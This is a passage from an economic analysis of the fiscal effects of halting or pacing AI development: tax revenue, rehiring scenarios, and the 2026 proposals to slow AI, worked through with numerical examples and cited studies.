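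Outsiders matter because they make demand for the group's own output more elastic. If the group supplies a share *s* of the market:

elasticity the group faces = [market elasticity − (1 − *s*) × outsiders' response] ÷ *s*

The outsiders' response is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. If a group has 40% of the market, the market elasticity is −0.2 and outsiders respond by 0.1%, the group faces an elasticity of −0.65 and gains from a small cut. If outsiders respond by 0.5%, the group faces an elasticity of −1.25 and loses from the same cut. Outsiders usually respond more as time passes, so a group that gains from a limit in the first year can be losing money from it by the fifth.

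Members also have a reason to cheat. If a 10% cut in output raises the price by 50%, a member that makes the cut earns $135 for every $100 it earned before, while one that keeps producing as usual earns $150.

#### Would limiting AI pay?

The jump in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests that demand for computing is fairly inelastic over a few weeks. Customers can't store computing for a shortage, as they can with oil, so a sudden limit might raise prices sharply.

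Demand may be elastic over several years. The price of a token has fallen while total spending on AI has grown, as would happen if demand were elastic. But models also improved in those years and attracted customers who would have paid the old price, so the figures don't isolate the effect of price. Demand is also likely to be more elastic when governments restrict a single model, because customers can switch to another, than when there is a worldwide shortage of chips, which leaves them few alternatives.

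A group that included the main makers of advanced chips might have more control over its market than OPEC has over oil. The World Bank finds that only a few economies can build the most advanced AI hardware, so countries outside the group would struggle to expand production quickly. But China is developing its own chips, and high prices would encourage it to make more. Developers would also keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing.

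Higher revenue for AI companies doesn't always mean higher tax revenue for their government. When a limit on supply raises the price of oil, exporters collect most of the increase from foreigners. An AI company may sell mainly to businesses at home, which deduct what they pay from their own taxable profits. Suppose a limit raises an AI company's sales from $100 to $135 and its costs don't change. At a 21% tax rate, the company owes $7.35 more, and the treasury keeps all of it if the customers are abroad. If the customers are all domestic businesses taxed at the same rate, their larger deductions cancel that gain, and the treasury also loses tax on whatever they would have earned with the AI they can no longer buy.

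The form of the limit would decide which countries benefit. A cap on new data centres would help the owners of existing ones and hurt chip makers, including South Korea's. A cap on chip production could instead help chip makers, who would sell fewer chips at higher prices, and hurt data centre owners. Governments could also sell a limited number of permits to run data centres. AI revenue would then be more like an oil royalty, because companies would pay the treasury for the right to use scarce capacity. Finance ministries would also have a financial reason to keep some AI running.

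### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

The main proposals in 2026 were to slow AI development, which would put much less revenue at risk than switching AI off. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Developing these tools would cost treasuries little, though using them could cost more.

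Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The laws might also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

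Governments would still collect most taxes during such a wait, as they would during a pause in training. A developer might even use the computing power it had set aside for research to serve more customers, which would temporarily raise its taxable profit.

The cost would come from delaying later models. If the next model would add $10 billion a year to its developer's profit, a 90-day delay would cost about $2.5 billion in profit, or roughly $520 million in tax at 21%. If every new generation were delayed by 90 days, the developer would be almost a year behind its original schedule after four generations. Chip makers could lose orders if developers expanded more slowly, and California could lose revenue as soon as investors expected slower growth.

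Congress was also considering limits. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government restrict how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, investment falls during that interval because investors know that a restriction may be coming but can't yet tell how strict it will be. The delay could still be worthwhile if the government used the time to write clear rules.

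David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. Limits on output can benefit producers, as OPEC's have. Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days would benefit American AI developers depends largely on who else has to wait. If foreign rivals were four months behind and only the American developers waited 90 days, they could lose three-quarters of their lead, and some of the profit that the United States taxes would go to their rivals. If the rivals waited too, the American developers would keep their lead, and most of the profit from it would arrive 90 days late.

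## Which taxes remain after AI is withdrawn

A government that stops AI loses the tax on AI profits, but it may get back some tax on wages if employers rehire the people AI had replaced. Oil is a poor comparison because oil income usually adds to the government's other taxes instead of replacing them. Heavy oil exports can hurt other industries by pushing up the exchange rate, but those industries would need years to recover after the exports stopped.

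### One job, worked through

Suppose an employer pays a worker $100,000 a year and the government collects 30% of that in tax. An AI service then does the same work for $20,000. The employer's profit rises by $80,000, and the AI supplier makes a profit of $5,000 on its fee. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the treasury collects $17,850 on the employer's added profit and the supplier's profit.

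| | Tax on the worker's pay | Tax on the extra profits | Treasury's gain or loss from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | $0 | $17,850 | |
| AI stops and the employer rehires the worker on the same pay | $30,000 | $0 | +$12,150 |
| AI stops and nobody does the work | $0 | $0 | −$17,850 |

The last row assumes the work was worth $100,000 to the employer, the same amount the worker cost. If the work was worth more, the employer loses more profit and the treasury loses more tax.

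When AI has replaced many workers, the result depends on the share *p* of them that employers take back:

change in revenue per job = $30,000 × *p* − $17,850

The treasury breaks even when employers refill about 60 of every 100 jobs at the old pay. If they refill only 40, it loses $5,850 per job.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **New jobs.** A replaced worker who finds another job is paying tax again before AI stops. If the new job pays more than $40,500, the treasury loses money when the worker goes back to the old one.
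- **Benefit payments.** If the government was paying the unemployed worker $15,000 a year, rehiring saves that too, and the gain rises to $27,150.
- **Lower prices.** Competition may force the employer to pass its $80,000 saving on to customers. The treasury then collects only $1,050 from the AI supplier, plus whatever tax arises when customers spend what they saved.
- **Other taxes on people.** The tax scholar Bogenschneider, in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, points out that people also pay sales tax, value-added tax and property tax, and that machines don't.
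- **The supplier's costs.** The other $15,000 of the fee pays for chips, electricity and staff, and some of it is taxable income for somebody.
- **Workers who keep their jobs.** If AI makes eight other employees productive enough to earn $5,000 more each, they pay $12,000 more tax. Withdrawing AI would lose that, and cancel nearly all the gain from rehiring the ninth.

Withdrawing AI raises the most tax revenue when AI has left people out of work who could quickly return to well-paid jobs. If those people find new jobs while AI is still in use, as is commonly predicted, withdrawing it raises less revenue, which weakens the case that AI is easy to halt.

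### RAND's four scenarios

*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) summarises research by RAND, an American research organisation, on how much federal revenue AI could put at risk. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, and AI could displace an estimated 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be affected most. Because they earn a lot, the government would lose more tax than if the same number of jobs were lost at average pay.

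The researchers built four scenarios by varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether suppliers charge monopoly prices for AI or sell it at about what it costs to run. They then used a model of the federal budget to estimate income, payroll and corporate taxes in each scenario.

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) applies the framework to an economy in which AI displaces 10% of workers and to one in which it displaces everyone. If a few suppliers control AI, most of the lost pay becomes business profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. If AI is cheap and widely available, new competitors undercut existing firms, prices fall, and corporate tax revenue falls along with labour tax revenue. Even if displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay, the budget loss would be equivalent to that of a recession.

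The one-job example shows how much these scenarios matter to a government considering a halt. The figures below, which are not RAND's, assume that a monopoly supplier is American, that competition passes every saving on to customers when AI sells at cost, and that a worker who finds a new job earns $70,000.

| Treasury's gain or loss if AI stops and the worker returns | Monopoly prices | AI sold at cost |
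|---|---|---|
| The worker had found no other job | +$12,150 | +$30,000 |
| The worker had found a $70,000 job | −$8,850 | +$9,000 |

By this measure, governments should find cheap AI easier to give up than expensive AI, because they were collecting little revenue from it. But voters would lose the low prices. A government might also find it harder to repay its debts while prices are falling, because it owes a fixed number of dollars and collects fewer dollars in revenue.

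Labour taxes make up roughly two-thirds of the $5.6 trillion that CBO expected the federal government to collect in 2026, or about $3.7 trillion. If AI displaced a tenth of the work behind that revenue, the government would lose about $373 billion a year in labour taxes. If tax on the extra profits replaced three-fifths of this, as in the example with a profitable domestic supplier, the shortfall would be about $150 billion, or 2.7% of total revenue. If it replaced none, the shortfall would be 6.7%. The shortfall would be larger if AI took over well-paid work, and smaller if people found new jobs.

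### Growth with and without revenue

The example holds the amount of work fixed, but AI may increase it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models 2026 to 2030. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and the people it displaces have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

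Yet workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, as the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%, but GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been, and 45.2% of 132.4 is almost 60.

A halt could cost the treasury a great deal even if every displaced worker returned to their old job. For every $100 of GDP without AI, workers earn $60 and owners of capital earn $40. If labour income is taxed at 30% and capital income at 21%, the government collects $26.40. With AI, labour income is about the same, but capital income is nearly $73, and the government collects $33.20. The government would lose a fifth of that revenue if the economy returned to its state without AI. Governments often collect much less than 21% of capital income, but even at 10% the loss would be about an eighth.

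In the modest scenario, governments have little tax revenue to lose or recover when AI is withdrawn, because AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues are more pessimistic in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, written for the Windfall Trust, a group that works on the economic effects of AI. They argue that productivity growth may not bring the revenue growth governments have been counting on. Revenue can lag when income moves from wages to lower-taxed or foreign profits, or when the gains reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which governments don't tax as income.

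One simulation follows an average OECD country over ten years in six scenarios. Total tax revenue is roughly flat in the best scenario and up to 15% lower in the worst. Including the cost of supporting displaced workers, the loss is as much as 28%. A country with such losses might gain from withdrawing AI, because it had lost more in taxes than AI had brought in.

Much of the disagreement comes from which country is collecting the tax. The United States can tax the profits of its own AI developers, while the average OECD country loses wage taxes when work moves to AI suppliers it mostly can't tax. In the one-job example, a monopoly supplier could charge nearly the worker's full salary and take almost all of the $85,000 profit out of the country. The customer's government would then collect almost nothing from AI, and would gain almost $30,000 if the worker returned.

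#### The case that the tax base will hold

ITIF, an American technology think tank, calculates in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) how far labour's share of income would have to fall to stop federal revenue from growing. The share was 57% in 2023, and would have to drop to about 52% within one year or roughly 21% within ten. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year. ITIF expects most displaced workers to move into other occupations, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

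ITIF's model shows that revenue is unlikely to collapse, but the growth in the model includes inflation, so revenue could rise in dollars and still buy less. A government considering a halt also needs to compare revenue with and without AI in the same year, rather than this year's revenue with last year's. In the model, each percentage-point fall in labour's share of income lowers revenue by about 1% from what it would otherwise have been. This overstates the loss, because the model doesn't add any tax on the profits that replace the wages.

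The budget can also improve when tax revenue rises little relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues first consider AI that raises everyone's income by the same proportion and adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the economy. After 30 years, GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise be, and federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, so they don't increase when workers become more productive.

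A finance ministry that counted only lost taxes would therefore understate the cost of halting this kind of AI. But Dynan and colleagues warn that some of the savings may not materialize. If incomes rise quickly, voters may not accept pensions and public services that keep falling further behind.

Their fourth scenario is much worse for workers. AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to well-off owners of capital. According to an interview published by Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, the fall in debt ranges from 39 to 49% of GDP across all four scenarios. AI could thus destroy many jobs and still leave the federal budget better off, provided the government gave no extra help to the people who lost them.

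World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* predicts that job losses will create strong pressure for new policies to help, even where the losses have little automatic effect on the budget. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the federal deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that effects particular to AI, such as longer lives, could offset more than half of the improvement. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) puts the new net revenue in an optimistic scenario at $1 trillion a year by 2036, equal to 18% of what CBO expected the government to collect in 2026.

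### Has AI reduced labour taxes yet?

No published account shows a fall in labour-tax revenue that AI clearly caused. In January, Korinek and Lockwood wrote in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the link between AI and disappointing job figures was not yet clear, though some evidence for it was emerging. Amodei had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but by May he was saying that it might transform and multiply jobs instead (Fortune, 2026).

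Income and payroll taxes provided 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to Price and Suresh, and CBO projected 82% for 2026. This drop may not be the start of the predicted decline, because the United States sharply raised its tariffs in 2025, and extra tariff revenue lowers the share of every other tax even if nobody loses a job. Labour's share of national income is also a poor sign of AI's effect. It was already at the bottom of its range since the 1950s in 2023, when few companies had done much with AI.

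Income tax revenue has risen in the places that earn the most from AI. South Korea's finance ministry expected it to grow by about 17% in 2026, helped by chip makers' bonuses, and California's total tax revenue was ahead of forecast. Revenue can rise even if AI has eliminated other jobs, because a few large bonuses can add more tax than the loss of many clerical jobs removes, especially since governments tax high pay at higher rates.

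A small loss would also be hard to detect. If AI had cut revenue from American income and payroll taxes by 1%, the federal government would be collecting about $46 billion a year less, but tax on AI-related share gains could offset part of that. The loss should show first in a country that uses a lot of AI but makes little of it, because no boom in shares or chips would hide it.

In late 2026, a finance minister could not count on a halt to AI to restore much wage tax revenue. Governments were already collecting tax on AI profits, chips and shares, but any wage tax lost to AI was still too small to detect in the accounts. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the unknowns that would determine how this changes, including how far labour's share of income falls and whether pay becomes more unequal.

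### How long AI has been in use

The longer AI is in use, the fewer former staff employers can rehire and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about skills, the fewer young people are trained to replace them. World Commerce Review predicts that people whose work AI takes over will struggle to find jobs that match their skills, and that some will leave the labour force. These displaced workers could be the easiest people to rehire at first but become the hardest over time.

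Suppose that with each year of AI use, a tenth of the former workers who could still return to their old jobs become unavailable, and that employers can't find replacements. Anyone who has retired or moved to another job pays the same tax whether or not AI stops. The formula then gives these results for each job that AI took over.

| Years of AI use before withdrawal | Share of jobs refilled | Treasury's gain or loss per job, per year |
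|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +$9,150 |
| 3 | 73% | +$4,020 |
| 5 | 59% | −$135 |
| 10 | 35% | −$7,390 |

The gain becomes a loss after about five years. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the real rate would differ between jobs. A shop could replace a cashier within weeks, while a hospital that had stopped training radiologists would need many years. Employers could also train new people in any occupation if they offered enough pay, which would move the later rows back towards a gain.

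Companies built around AI from the start have no former staff to rehire if AI is withdrawn. A company founded in 2026 with three employees and a thousand AI agents might close, and the treasury would lose the tax on its three employees' wages as well as the tax on its profit. The longer AI has been in use, the more companies like this there are likely to be.

#### Short halts and early pauses

Rehiring also takes time. If an employer needs two years to refill the job in the example, the treasury loses $17,850 in each of those years and gains $12,150 a year afterwards. The treasury would need about three more years to recover its losses, even without counting interest.

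An employer who expects AI to return in six months may not rehire. Recruiting and training someone is expensive, and the employer would soon have to dismiss them. The employer might instead ask existing staff to work overtime, which brings in some tax, or leave the work undone. A short halt could then take away most of the tax on AI profits and restore little of the tax on wages.

A pause in training would not bring any jobs back, since existing models would stay in service, but it could prevent some job losses. If the next generation of models would have replaced a worker and left them unemployed, delaying it by a year keeps $30,000 of wage tax and gives up $17,850 of profit tax. The government is $12,150 better off, and the employer doesn't need to rehire the worker because they never left. The same argument applies, on a smaller scale, to the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposed. But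 the government would lose any growth the next models would have brought, as well as some tax on chips and shares.

#### When governments change their taxes

Governments are unlikely to keep relying on wages if wages shrink. Korinek and Lockwood examine how taxes should change as AI takes over more work. They use a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

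Capital's share of income is *α*, so labour receives the remaining 1 − *α*. A 30% tax on labour income raises 18% of output if *α* is 0.4, but only 3% if *α* rises to 0.9. Even a 100% tax could not raise more than labour's share, so labour-tax revenue as a share of output approaches zero as *α* approaches one.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to consumption taxes first. People still buy things when they live on dividends or public payments, so a tax on spending reaches income that a wage tax misses. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). A 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth.

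A shift to consumption taxes would make a government's revenue more secure while AI was running, but the government would gain less from stopping AI. Suppose the government replaces the taxes in the one-job example with a 25% consumption tax, and everyone spends all their income at home. The worker's $100,000 would bring in $20,000, and the $85,000 of profit that replaces it would bring in $17,000. The treasury would gain only $3,000 from stopping AI and rehiring the worker, compared with $12,150 under the old taxes. For the treasury to break even, employers would have to refill 85% of the jobs, up from 60%.

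Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of what they earn, leaving little pay, profit or human consumption to tax. They propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. At that rate, a tax on $1 trillion of such capital would raise $40 billion a year. If the government then stopped the AI, the capital would lose most of its value and the tax would lose most of its revenue. Because there would be no large source of wage taxes to revive, the government would depend on AI much as Kuwait depends on oil.

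A government that relies on AI revenue might be worse prepared for a halt than Kuwait, which could borrow against its savings in 2026 because they didn't consist of oil. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments set up wealth funds to invest in AI companies, so that the public shares in the gains. Such a fund would do well while AI grew, but a halt would cut the value of its shares just as tax revenue fell.
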